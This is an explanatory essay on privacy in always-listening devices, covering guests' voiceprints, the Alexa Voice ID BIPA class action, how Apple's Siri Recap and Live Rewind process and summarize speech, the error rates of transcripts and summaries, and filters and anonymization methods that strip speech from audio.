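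Even a low false-acceptance rate can cause trouble in a shared home. If a smart speaker knows four voices and wrongly accepts a stranger 4% of the time for each, a guest has about a 15% chance of being mistaken for one of the four, assuming the errors are independent. A stricter threshold would make this rarer, with the same trade-off as for wake words.

To determine that a guest isn't the host, the software has to compute an embedding of her voice too. If it deletes that embedding after the comparison, little remains for anyone to misuse. But if it stores the embedding under a label such as "unknown voice 3", it can recognize her on her next visit and will have a voiceprint she never agreed to.

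Diarization often uses the same kind of embedding without a stored reference. The software cuts a recording into short stretches, compares them and groups the ones that sound alike, so that a transcript can show Speaker A and Speaker B. These labels apply only within that recording, but if somebody says "Thanks, Dana", a reader can work out who Speaker B is. Apple's Siri Recap does not identify or separate speakers, although its summaries may include names that people say aloud.

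### What a voice gives away

Kröger, Lutz and Raschke (2020), in *Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis*, reviewed research on what software can infer from speech, including age, gender, emotion, personality, regional origin, sleepiness, intoxication and state of health. A privacy review reasonably includes anything that researchers have inferred with some success, but that standard is much lower than being right about a particular guest.

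Sex is the easiest of these traits to infer from a voice. Men's voices are on average much lower than women's, so software correctly classifies most adults in a clear recording. It does worse with young children, whose voices differ little by sex, and it can misclassify anyone whose voice is unusually high or low, including some transgender people. Age is harder. Software can easily tell a child from an adult, but its age estimates for adults are commonly off by several years, which is accurate enough for choosing an advertisement but not for verifying that someone is 18.

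Recognizing emotion is even less reliable, partly because there is often no correct answer to check against. Researchers typically train software on recordings of actors performing anger or sadness, or on natural speech labeled by listeners, who often disagree. Software can detect that a voice is loud, fast or tense, but judging whether the speaker is angry or just telling a good story requires knowing the words and how that person normally talks. Such estimates may be useful in dementia care, where a person can't always say what is wrong and a caregiver can go and check.

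Claims about illness need the most caution. Some conditions, such as a cold or Parkinson's disease, can change the voice directly, but a high score in a study may come from something other than the illness. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (Coppock et al., 2024) used recordings from more than 67,000 people in Britain. At first, the software ranked a random infected person above a random uninfected one about 85% of the time. Among people with similar symptoms and backgrounds, this fell to 62%, where chance would give 50%. Much of the initial accuracy had come from differences in who was recorded, so asking people about their symptoms worked just as well.

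Unreliable inferences can still harm the guest. Software can't tell from her voice that she is waiting for a biopsy result, but it might label her anxious or depressed, and the friend couldn't tell whether the label was right. She could dispute a misquotation much more easily than a mood score she has never seen.

### Gundersen v. Amazon

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) explicitly covers voiceprints, along with fingerprints and face scans. Before collecting them, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one.

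The main test of this law for home speakers is a lawsuit over Alexa's Voice ID, which has let Alexa recognize enrolled users since October 2017. Lawyers know the case as Gundersen v. Amazon, though the court's caption spells the name "Gunderson" and the docket now lists it as Wilcosky v. Amazon. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the Alexa app asks users to "authorize the creation, use, improvement, and storage of your voice ID", and they then read several phrases aloud. One plaintiff read ten phrases, and the other two read four each.

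The plaintiffs argue that this wasn't proper notice, because no screen mentioned a voiceprint or biometric data. Amazon replies that users consented in writing and that there is no evidence Voice ID creates voiceprints. Most of Amazon's technical explanation is redacted in the public version of the opinion. Judge Franklin Valderrama didn't decide either point, but ruled in November 2025 that the answers would be the same for everyone who enrolled. He therefore certified a class of all people in Illinois for whom Amazon created a voiceprint on or after June 27, 2014.

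Amazon has acknowledged that from October 2017 to June 2023, roughly 1.18 million people whose billing addresses were in Illinois signed up for Voice ID. At one violation each, damages would come to about $1.2 billion if Amazon was negligent and $5.9 billion if it was reckless. Michael Gunderson can't represent the class because he enrolled in 2022, when he was already suing over Voice ID, and Valderrama found that he knew or should have known what enrolling would do.

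In March 2026, a federal appeals court declined to hear Amazon's challenge to the class, according to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025, since updated). Mediation had failed in February, and the parties scheduled a second attempt for October 29. As of early October there was no settlement and no finding that Amazon had broken the law.

Lawyers at Duane Morris, on the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, expect Amazon to rely heavily on the argument that Voice ID makes no voiceprints. A separate lawsuit suggests a possible rebuttal. The *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026) alleges that Amazon's documentation for two business products uses the word "voiceprint" for what they extract, and that Amazon specifically requires its cloud customers to comply with BIPA. Those products aren't Alexa, so this is suggestive at best.

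Other courts have reached different results. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Biometric Suit Over John Hancock Customer Calls* (2026) reports that Amazon and a vendor won an Illinois biometric case over recorded service calls, and that an appeals court upheld the result in May. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026) reports that in June a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Meta collected voiceprints from Messenger users. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, the parties still dispute whether Meta obtained the recordings in a way capable of identifying the speaker. The dispute matters beyond Meta because anyone with the right software can make a voiceprint from an ordinary recording of clear speech.

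The Alexa evidence concerns people who enrolled, so the case may never settle what the law requires for guests. Guests see no setup screen and sign nothing. If a court held that briefly computing an embedding of a guest's voice counts as collecting a voiceprint, companies would find it hard to offer speaker recognition lawfully in any Illinois home that has visitors.

### Which detections need permission

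Devices have the clearest reason to detect smoke and carbon monoxide alarms by default. The sound comes from a machine, everyone in the building benefits from the alert, including guests, and a false alert only makes the owner glance at a phone. If a speaker already analyzes sound for its wake word, people nearby lose little privacy when it also checks for alarms, as long as it does so on the device and keeps only the alert. Users should decide whether a device detects doorbells or breaking glass. Even if they turn this on, the device should delete the alerts after a day or so, because a year of doorbell times would show when the household had visitors.

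Devices usually track the sounds of taps, cutlery and doors in order to track a person. That person should decide whether to allow it, even if somebody else bought the device. For example, a son who installs a speaker to check that his mother is eating needs her agreement. Owners also need the agreement of anyone who shares their home. People won't ask dinner guests to approve an activity log, so the user should be able to pause it for the evening, and the software should never try to identify visitors.

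A device should also have the agreement of the person whose coughing, snoring or crying it detects, or of a parent if that person is a baby. Laput and colleagues suggest that a watch could count its wearer's coughs to catch an illness early, which seems a good thing for a wearer to choose. But the watch will also pick up a guest's coughs. It should ignore the fainter coughs, even though this will cause some errors, because checking whose cough it heard would mean analyzing the guest more closely in order to leave her out.

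People should be able to enroll only their own voices, and a device should delete the embedding of any voice it doesn't recognize right after the comparison. It should estimate a person's mood or illness only if that person has asked it to, and should share the estimate only with them. An emergency may justify an exception, since someone who is choking can't change a setting, but curiosity about a friend's mood does not, because the wearer can ask the friend.

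## How conversations become transcripts and summaries

In September 2026 Apple announced Audio Intelligence, a group of listening features for the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4. Two of them turn conversation into text. Siri Recap writes short notes about conversations during the day, and Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech word for word. Both are off until the wearer turns them on. *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) dates the first developer beta to November 3. A week later, *Siri Recap is live for Apple Watch* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reported that Siri Recap had reached the public beta.

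Apple explains the design on a support page and in an 11-page paper, the *Audio Intelligence Privacy Overview*. Outsiders have so far tested mainly the final summaries, so most of what follows about the earlier stages is Apple's own account.

### Siri Recap, from the microphone to the Siri app

Suppose the friend in the kitchen is wearing a Series 12 with Siri Recap turned on. A small model on the watch's S11 chip first checks whether anybody nearby is talking. It works like a wake-word detector that responds to any conversation. According to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026), the model also checks that the wearer is part of the conversation. But in the passages of its paper quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work*, Apple says only that the model detects "whether a conversation has started". If that is all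 it does, this stage can't filter out conversations the wearer isn't part of.

Once the model detects a conversation, the watch stores sound in a buffer inside the Secure Exclave, a compartment of the chip that the operating system, apps and wearer can't read. The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to a matching compartment on the paired iPhone. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, a blog post by a specialist who extracts evidence from Apple devices, adds that the two devices use a dedicated channel on top of Bluetooth. The iPhone decrypts and transcribes the sound, and both devices delete the audio.

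A full transcript therefore exists for a short time, but nobody can open it. A language model on the iPhone then shortens it to less than half its length. According to Apple, the model removes filler words, repetition and anything that suggests the tone of the conversation, and keeps the topics.

The length of a summary is a poor measure of how much it reveals. A guest might say: "So, um, I had the biopsy on Monday, and they said it'd be Thursday, Thursday or Friday, before I hear anything. Work doesn't know, obviously, so, you know, please don't say anything." A model could condense those 32 words to 12, such as "Had biopsy Monday; result Thursday or Friday. Work doesn't know; keep private". It would have cut nearly two-thirds of the words but kept everything the guest would mind other people reading.

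The iPhone encrypts the condensed text and sends it to Apple's cloud with some context. This context can include calendar entries, what is playing on the phone and a rough location such as "home" or "grocery store", but not GPS coordinates. A larger model there writes a title, a summary and key points. The result goes back to the phone and watch, and the wearer can view, edit and save it in the Siri app or export it to other apps such as Notes.

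### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers write the summary. They handle AI requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the server has to decrypt it to summarize it, so the wearer's privacy depends on what the server's software does with the readable text. Apple says the servers use the text only for the request, never store it and give Apple's staff no access. It also says independent experts can verify this, which is better assurance than a promise alone.

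Preston (2026) reports in *Apple's AI pitch will live or die by its privacy promise* that the system now also runs on Google's servers, and that Apple considers it as private there as processing on the device. Apple may be right, but experts now have Google's data centers to examine as well.

Apple lets wearers turn on a report on their iPhone and export a log of the requests the phone has sent to Private Cloud Compute, including requests that began on a watch. Wearers can use the log to see that a conversation went to the cloud, but not to confirm that the server deleted it, and the guest has no access to the log.

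As with Bee's encryption, none of this keeps the biopsy from the friend, who still gets the summary.

### Live Rewind

Live Rewind handles much less speech. While it is on, the watch keeps the most recent sound in a protected audio buffer. When the wearer presses the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the watch, twice, the watch sends the last 15 seconds to the iPhone, which transcribes them and returns the text. The television dialogue in the false-wake tests ran at 131 words a minute. At that pace, 15 seconds is about 33 words, just enough for everything the guest said about her biopsy.

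Apple's Live Rewind transcribes audio from before the user requests a transcript, so its buffer must already be filling by then. Apple says the feature "only activates when you deliberately double-press the Digital Crown", which is true of the transcription but not of the buffering.

The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. Either choice also sends the text to Private Cloud Compute. Otherwise it stays on the two devices and lasts about a minute.

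Live Rewind gives a more exact record than Siri Recap, but I expect most guests would prefer it if they had to choose, because it transcribes speech only when the wearer has missed something. It also makes a sound when it runs, which Siri Recap does not. Fifteen seconds of text may be all that someone who is hard of hearing needs to stay in the conversation.

### Whom the limits protect

Apple has built several limits into these features. Some mainly protect the user, and some also help people nearby.

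| Limit | Effect for the user | Effect for bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| The devices delete audio after transcribing it | A thief or a court can't obtain a recording | Nobody can replay their voices |
| Summaries don't label speakers | Notes are less useful | Some anonymity, unless somebody says a name |
| Siri Recap omits financial data, government ID numbers, authentication data and some personal identifiers | Less to lose if somebody reads the phone | The same, but Apple doesn't list health |
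| Summaries can delete themselves after one, three or seven days | Old notes don't pile up | Helps only if the user doesn't save or export them |
| Saved summaries sync with end-to-end encryption | Apple can't read them | Outsiders can't read them, but the user can |
| Under-18s can't use either feature | Keeps young people from using them | None for a child who is talking nearby |
| Siri Recap pauses while the user listens through paired headphones | Fewer notes about music and videos | Some protection until the headphones come off |

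The forensic specialist argues in the post that every safeguard protects the user's data and none gives bystanders any say. Privacy advocates, including Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Whittaker much the same for *Watch what you say* (2026). They are right that bystanders have no say, but deleting the audio does protect them, because the user can't play their voices to anyone and nobody can make a voiceprint from the file years later. In *Audio Intelligence*, Tsai's (2026) collection of reactions, Wiley Hodges credits Apple with removing the fear of audio recordings and detailed transcripts, but says people are still left to wonder whether a watch is taking notes.

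Siri Recap filters out some sensitive information, and Apple's examples include bank details and passwords. These are easy for a filter to recognize, and a leak of them can cost somebody money the same day. The filter may cover more than Apple's examples, but nothing Apple has published indicates that it would remove a mention of a biopsy, which is the kind of thing people most want to keep private. Apple also warns that the filter may miss things it is meant to remove.

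Siri Recap is also limited to listening through the watch, even though an iPhone has microphones and does much of the processing. The technology writer John Gruber, also in Tsai's collection, thinks this protects people, because nobody can hide a phone in a conference room and collect summaries of a meeting they didn't attend. This is true only if the watch listens only while it is unlocked and on the wearer's wrist. In that case, a friend who stepped out to take a call would take the microphone with her, whereas she might leave behind a Bee clipped to a bag.

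### A café and a therapy session

However, someone can be in the room without being part of the conversation. In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, written for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) describes testing the beta by wearing a Series 12 over the Thanksgiving weekend with Siri Recap set to run all day.

In a café on the Monday, Cox chatted with a barista, who didn't know about the watch. A summary arrived about ten minutes later and included the barista's cheap purchase of a video game. Cox then sat typing in a corner, and the watch summarized the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans, what some friends had done while drunk and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lives. Cox hadn't consciously heard any of it.

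At home, the watch summarized a therapy session Cox's partner was having, including specifics of the discussion, and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026) adds that the partner read the therapy summary and said it was inaccurate.

According to Apple's documentation, the software uses how long and how clearly people speak to "prioritize" the wearer's own conversations over those between passersby. Cox concludes that this isn't what happens. The software may still have worked as Apple designed it, because to prioritize is to rank, and while Cox was typing he had no conversation of his own to rank first. A barista who talks clearly for several minutes at a time would score well on both duration and clarity.

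Apple's reply to Cox supports this reading. The company repeated that the feature summarizes whatever conversation is most audible to the wearer, and gave the example of a lecture in a quiet room. A student at a lecture is as silent as a man typing in a café, so software that accepts the lecture based only on how clear and continuous the speech is will also accept the barista's speech.

This was one reporter's test of unfinished software on its most intrusive setting, and it doesn't show how often the mistake happens. A schedule limited to working hours would have prevented the captures at home that weekend, but not the café summaries on a Monday afternoon. The café's customers had no way of knowing which setting Cox had chosen.

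According to Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, Victoria Song of The Verge found that her watch summarized TikTok videos playing on her phone as though they were part of her life. The videos are public, so this harms nobody in them, but a wearer who searches their recaps months later might find a stranger's illness or breakup recorded as their own.

Apple could fix much of that without collecting more information about anyone. Siri Recap already pauses when the wearer listens through headphones, and it could also pause when the phone plays a video through its own speaker, which the phone can already detect. It would still pick up a television across the room.

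### Recognizing the wearer

Song attributes the trouble to Apple's decision not to train Siri Recap on the wearer's voice. If the watch could recognize its wearer, it could discard any conversation in which the wearer never spoke. That rule would have excluded the therapy session and the conversations of the other café customers. It would not have excluded the barista's chat with Cox, because Cox spoke in it.

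It requires a voiceprint of the wearer, and voiceprints make mistakes. In the tests by Nicolaou and Efstratiou, the equal error rate for five-second clips was 12% when the background was louder than the voice. Suppose a watch in a noisy café checks 20 such clips from a conversation between strangers. If it keeps the conversation after a single match, the chance of keeping it by mistake is:

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%

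If the watch requires six matches out of 20 clips, the chance falls to about 3%. A wearer who spoke in half the clips would nearly always pass, but one who mostly listened and spoke in only two would usually fail, and the watch would discard the conversation. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but a stranger who sounds like the wearer would match repeatedly. In practice, a watch should do better than 12%, because its wearer's mouth is usually closer to it than anyone else's.

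That closeness might even make the voiceprint unnecessary. In open air, sound from a mouth 40 centimeters from the watch arrives about 17 decibels louder than equally loud speech from three meters away:

20 × log₁₀(3 / 0.4) ≈ 17.5

A rule based on loudness would need no stored description of anyone's voice. It would be less reliable indoors, where walls reflect sound, and could fail when a barista shouts over an espresso machine or the wearer puts a hand in a pocket. But it only has to detect that the wearer spoke at some point, which is easier than labeling every sentence.

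If loudness proves too unreliable, I think Apple should offer the voiceprint. Leaving it out protects the wearer, who chose to buy a listening device and could agree to enroll, but it also means that strangers end up in the wearer's notes. iPhones already compare voices with samples of the owner's when they check for "Hey Siri", so Apple already handles this kind of data. As with any speaker recognition, the watch should delete strangers' voiceprints right after the comparison.

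People would then need to press a separate button to have the watch take notes on a lecture. Those who don't speak, or whose speech the software recognizes poorly, would also need the button for conversations. Pressing it before a lecture is a small burden, and the person who presses it knows that the watch is taking notes.

MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks of testing that the privacy safeguards limit the feature's usefulness. The missing speaker labels probably do, but excluding strangers would make the product better as well as more private, since very few wearers want to know about the personal lives of people talking nearby in a café.

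### Keeping the audio or the transcript

Axios contrasts Apple's approach with gadgets that record entire conversations. The Limitless pendant is one of these. With it, the friend could replay the guest's account of the biopsy, hear that the guest was frightened and send the clip to somebody else. With Bee, she could reread and share the guest's exact words but would have no recording of her voice. With Siri Recap, she could reread and share only a paraphrase.

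One clear advantage of the fuller record is that people can check it. TechSpot points out that deleting the audio makes a summary harder to verify. When Cox's partner said the therapy summary was wrong, the couple had only their memories to check it against. With Limitless, they could have listened to the recording.

For a work meeting that everybody has agreed to record, I'd keep the recording, because people can use it to settle arguments about what was said. In a kitchen or a therapy session, keeping the whole conversation to correct a few sentences exposes the speaker far more than errors in the summary would. The device could instead keep the transcript until the end of the day and then delete it, which would let the wearer correct the summary while they still remember the conversation.

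Limitless also had a feature that Apple lacks, a "consent mode" for new voices, described in Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*. This use of voice recognition would serve bystanders directly. But media reports at the time said the mode was off by default, which Irina Raicu, the university's director of internet ethics, called a troubling signal. A guest would have had to rely on the wearer to find the setting and turn it on.

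### Errors in summaries

A summary passes through at least three stages that can introduce errors: speech recognition, condensation and the final summary. Engineers usually measure the first by word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words spoken

This formula gives every word equal weight. If the software drops "um" from the guest's 32 words, the error rate is about 3%. If it drops "doesn't" from "Work doesn't know", the rate is the same, but the friend may conclude that the guest's colleagues know about the biopsy and mention it to one of them.

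Speech recognition can also invent phrases. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's transcription model Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more likely in recordings with long pauses. Newer models have improved, but a watch that runs all day will record many pauses, and people who speak slowly may again get the worst transcripts.

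Most omissions in a summary are intentional. Half an hour of talk is about 3,900 words, so a 60-word summary is less than one-sixtieth as long. The model has to select what mattered without some of the evidence. Apple, for example, removes signs of tone before the text reaches the cloud. If a friend says "I'm never speaking to my sister again" and everybody laughs, the summary may wrongly report a family rift.

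The filter for harmful content could cause a more serious omission. Apple designed Siri Recap to leave out language that promotes self-harm, which is sensible for generated text. But if a crude filter also removes a person's account of their own suicidal thoughts, the summary of a frightening conversation could read like a summary of an ordinary chat about work. Apple hasn't explained how the filter distinguishes such an account from language that promotes self-harm. Adding a note that the summary is incomplete would be safer than omitting the account without notice.

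A transcript with speaker labels can attribute a sentence to the wrong person, while Siri Recap leaves out the speaker, so the reader has to guess. "Biopsy result expected Thursday or Friday" in the friend's Siri app looks like a note about her own health, and her husband would be alarmed to find it. If her calendar says "Dinner with Dana", a reader might decide that Dana is ill, even if somebody else at the table had the biopsy. Leaving out the speaker is meant to protect people, but in this case it could spread a rumor about the wrong person.

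Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured such errors in other systems. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, they checked summaries of short written chats by hand and found that more than 35% were inconsistent with the chat. Some mixed up who did what. The models they tested predate today's chatbots, so this figure is too high for a current product.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 450 notes that language models wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. They found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' 12,999 sentences, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. Clinicians rated 44% of the inventions as major errors, against about 17% of the omissions.

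The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so at an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, roughly a third of the notes would contain at least one invention if the inventions were spread at random. Shorter summaries have fewer sentences to get wrong, though each sentence has to cover more of the conversation. A consultation is also an easy case, with two people, one subject and a doctor who reads the note before filing it.

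Nobody appears to have published an error rate for Siri Recap. Apple warns that summaries may omit, misunderstand or misstate important details, and advises wearers to confirm anything that matters with the people involved. Although the watch deletes the audio, testers could measure the errors fairly easily by playing scripted conversations to it, as Dubois and colleagues played television to smart speakers, and comparing each summary with the script. They should count omissions, inventions and wrong attributions separately, and include scripts in which the wearer never speaks.

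Better wording would also help in the meantime. "Someone nearby said they were waiting for a biopsy result" is longer than "Biopsy result expected", but it doesn't imply that the result is the friend's, so her husband would be less likely to panic. If the watch could recognize its wearer, it could also separate what "you" said from what "someone else" said, without naming anyone else or storing their voice. The guest still couldn't correct the summary unless the friend showed it to her.

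## Processing sound while discarding speech

If a device removes a guest's words before any software transcribes them, a summary can't report her biopsy, correctly or incorrectly. Engineers can remove speech by filtering the signal in the microphone's circuit, discarding detail from the audio, or detecting speech and cutting it out. When a function needs words, they can disguise the voices or keep only the user's. All of these methods leave behind some of the information they are meant to remove.

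The risk from any speech left in filtered audio depends on who obtains the audio. Someone listening through headphones will usually recover less than an attacker who knows how the filter works and trains a speech recognizer on its output.

### Listening above the speech band

Taps, blenders and even some light bulbs give off ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. In *PrivacyMic* (2021), Iravantchi, Ahuja and colleagues recorded 127 objects five times each and trained software to tell them apart. The software identified 89.9% of the clips from audible sound alone. Removing everything from 300 to 8,000 hertz, the range the researchers counted as speech, cut this to 50.5%. Adding ultrasound brought it back to 90.3%.

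The researchers then built a microphone board with filters that act on the electrical signal before the board converts it to numbers. The software never receives the speech band, so neither a hacker nor a later update can bring it back. (The prototype also has a switch position that lets everything through, which a product would have to leave out.)

In a kitchen, a bathroom and an office, the software recognized nine objects, or the absence of any, 98.9% of the time. With a stricter filter that removed all audible sound, its accuracy was 95.8%. In both cases it was trained and tested on the same objects in the same rooms, so its accuracy in an unfamiliar kitchen could be much lower.

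Some speech gets past an 8,000-hertz filter, mainly the hiss of sounds like "s". Eight people listened to about 30 seconds of filtered reading, and none could write down a single word, even after the researchers lowered the pitch of the remaining sound. One listener noticed the rhythm of speech. Three speech-recognition programs found no words either, but nobody had trained them on filtered speech. Iravantchi and colleagues expect future attacks to rely more on software than on human ears, and suggest raising the cutoff. With the cutoff at 20,000 hertz, accuracy on the 127 objects fell by only about 5%.

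According to The MagPi, a magazine about the Raspberry Pi computer, the system discards the ultrasound and keeps a log with the time and the name of each object. The log doesn't contain the guest's words, but it may contain signs of her visit. The most useful ultrasonic frequencies are beyond the range of most microphones, so companies can't add this kind of sensing to existing phones with an update.

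### Keeping only coarse features

A device with an ordinary microphone can discard most of the detail in the sound. SAMoSA, a research system for smartwatches, samples audio only 1,000 times a second. A recording can represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate:

1,000 / 2 = 500 hertz

That preserves a voice's pitch but loses most of what distinguishes one consonant from another. Another system, CoughSense, reduces each 150 milliseconds of sound to ten numbers chosen to describe coughs.

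Boovaraghavan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Kirigami*, rebuilt several of these filters and attacked them. They passed recorded sentences through each filter and retrained OpenAI's Whisper on the output, so that it learned what filtered words look like. They measured the result by word error rate, which for a privacy filter should be high. One test sentence was "pizzerias are convenient for quick lunch". From the CoughSense version, Whisper produced "pitcheeers are convenient for a quick lunch", which has one substitution and one insertion:

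(1 + 0 + 1) / 6 = 33%

The average error rate was 29% for CoughSense and 68% for SAMoSA, compared with 3% for unfiltered audio. A filter modeled on PrivacyMic had an error rate of 48%, but it kept only the frequencies below 300 hertz, so this wasn't a test of the ultrasonic board.

To test what such error rates mean in practice, the researchers showed ten people the recovered text. On average, 90% could infer the topic when the error rate was below 80%, so even SAMoSA's 68% offers little protection. A higher rate isn't always safe either. If software recovered only the word "biopsy" from the 32 words in which the guest described hers, and added no wrong words, the error rate would be 97%.

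Filters that remove words can also leave traits of the speaker in the audio. *FeatureSense* (2025) reports that software can still infer age and gender from audio in which speech has been masked. Chhaglani, Kandepuneni and Shenoy (2026) detected dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech hard to articulate, in audio without intelligible words. Such detection could let patients monitor their condition at home without recording conversations. A company could also use it to screen visitors' health without their knowledge, even with a device that has no access to their words.

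Scrambling speech protects privacy less than discarding it does. *Enforcing Speech Content Privacy in Environmental Sound Recordings using Segment-wise Waveform Reversal* (2025) describes software that divides a recording at quiet moments and reverses each piece. Researchers who study street noise can then keep the sound of voices without intelligible words. But reversal deletes nothing, and an attacker who found the same quiet moments could reverse each piece again to recover the words.

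Coarse features work best when an engineer designs them for a single sound. A standard American smoke alarm gives three half-second beeps and a pause, usually at about 3,000 hertz. PrivacyMic removes that frequency, so an ultrasonic sensor might miss the alarm. A better detector would measure the loudness around 3,000 hertz ten times a second and discard the waveform. Each beep would span about five readings, enough to recognize the pattern. Nearby speech would change the readings, but ten loudness values a second are far too few to reconstruct a word.

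### Finding and removing speech

The same researchers built a filter, also called Kirigami, to resist their own attack. The filter examines the spectrum of one short frame of sound at a time and scores how much it resembles speech from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the device discards the whole frame. The calculation uses 129 stored numbers and takes less than a thousandth of a second on a cheap chip.

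A lower threshold discards more speech but also more of other sounds. At a threshold of 0.5, software recognized 82% of activity sounds, but the retrained Whisper's transcription error rate was only 69%, below the researchers' own 80% cutoff. At 0.1, the error rate rose to 89%, but the filter wrongly discarded more non-speech sounds, such as the noise of a vacuum cleaner.

The filter did worse in real rooms. Seven people spoke and made everyday noises in a laboratory, a workshop and a conference room. With an extra step to subtract background noise, the version running on a small chip discarded 74% of the speech and 60% of the activity sounds. At those rates, a device would keep about a quarter of a guest's speech and lose most of the sounds its user wants it to recognize.

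A device can also limit how much it records at a time. *AnomaSense* (2026) caps each audio request at one second and masks any speech in it. At the pace of the television dialogue in the false-wake tests, that is about two words. Only a small preliminary check supports the masking, but even if it failed, the cap would limit how much speech was exposed, unless the device made many requests in a row.

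Muting the microphone whenever someone speaks is simpler, but it can make a sensor useless in a home where people talk or leave the radio on. Nicolaou and Efstratiou had this problem in their care homes, where a radio could cause the system to miss large parts of a resident's day. Their newer method removes speech from within the sound. A neural network looks at a spectrogram and gives each cell a number between 0 and 1. The software multiplies the cell by that number and converts the result back into sound:

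background = inverse transform (mask × original spectrogram)

If a guest talks while a tap is running, the network should give cells dominated by her voice a number near 0 and those dominated by the tap a number near 1. Nicolaou and Efstratiou trained the network on public recordings of speech mixed with household sounds, so they didn't need to record anyone's conversations at home.

They measured what an attacker could recover by the share of spoken words that Whisper got right:

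words recovered = words correctly recognized / words spoken

Word error rate would have been misleading here, because words in Whisper's output that nobody said raise the error rate without revealing anything that was said. The table gives results for the vacation home, with speech moderately louder than the background. The activity score is the average F1 score over nine activities.

| Processing | Activity score | Words recovered | Speaker equal error rate |
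|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 89.2% | 4.0% |
| Mute whenever someone speaks | 0.05 | 9.1% | 48.0% |
| Isolate speech with a noise-removal model, then subtract it | 0.38 | 17.8% | 26.1% |
| Mask speech within the sound | 0.66 | 6.8% | 40.9% |
| Background before the researchers added speech | 0.80 | 3.0% | 49.8% |

Activities are easier to recognize with the mask than with muting, and fewer words can be recovered, but muting hides the speaker's identity better. The 3.0% in the last row comes from chance matches. If the mask were applied to the guest's 32 words, Whisper would recover about two, one of them by chance.

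Engineers can train the network to favor either recognizing sounds or removing speech. In a test with 50 types of sound and loud speech, one version of the network scored 0.39 on recognition and let Whisper recover 3.5% of the words. Another version, which Nicolaou and Efstratiou chose, scored 0.48 but let Whisper recover 5.7%. For a device that only counts dishwasher cycles, the first would be better, since an occasional missed cycle does no harm.

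These numbers probably understate what a determined attacker could recover. Nicolaou and Efstratiou used a standard version of Whisper and excluded attackers who retrain it on filtered audio, the method Boovaraghavan and colleagues used to defeat the earlier filters. It is also unclear how much speech the filter removes in real homes. In phone recordings from participants' homes, the share of audio in which one detector found speech fell from 8.5% to 2.7% after filtering, but another detector's share fell only from 20.0% to 10.6%. The mask also removes some sounds a user might want, such as snoring and knocks on the door.

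### Changing the voice and keeping the words

Some functions need the words but not the speaker's voice. A phone could disguise the voices in a recording before sending it to a company for transcription, which would make it much harder for the company to create voiceprints.

Most voice anonymization software separates speech into its parts, such as the words, the pitch and the speaker's voice. It replaces the voice with another person's or an invented one and then synthesizes new speech. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research contest that began in 2020, compares such systems. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 edition, in which 13 teams submitted 36 systems.

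The organizers treat anonymization as a game against an attacker who has several recordings of each possible speaker and a copy of the anonymization software. The attacker uses the software to disguise those recordings also, and trains a speaker recognizer on disguised speech. The privacy score is the recognizer's equal error rate, where 50% means the attacker is only guessing. Word error rate measures how well the disguised speech preserves the words. Unweighted average recall measures how well software can still recognize four emotional states: neutral, sad, angry and happy.

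average recall = (recall₁ + recall₂ + recall₃ + recall₄) / 4

Software that always answered "neutral" would recognize every neutral clip and no others, so it would score (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25%.

| Processing | Equal error rate | Word error rate | Emotion recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Voice conversion designed to keep emotion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Random choice of conversion or resynthesis for each utterance | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
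| Resynthesis: transcribe, then read aloud in a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

The system with the best privacy score transcribes speech and reads the transcript aloud in a synthetic voice. This hides the speaker's voice no better than deleting the audio and keeping a transcript, as Bee does, and it exposes the words just as fully.

Equal error rates are easier to judge with a particular group in mind. Suppose an attacker has a clip from a dinner for five and a sample of each person's voice. Over many clips, the share of the attacker's matches that are right would be:

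(1 − EER) / ((1 − EER) + 4 × EER)

This is 84% for original speech and 26% at an equal error rate of 41.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. But the protection depends on the attacker. When other teams competed to build stronger attacks, systems with equal error rates above 40% dropped to the category that starts at 20%. At exactly 20%, half of the attacker's matches would be right.

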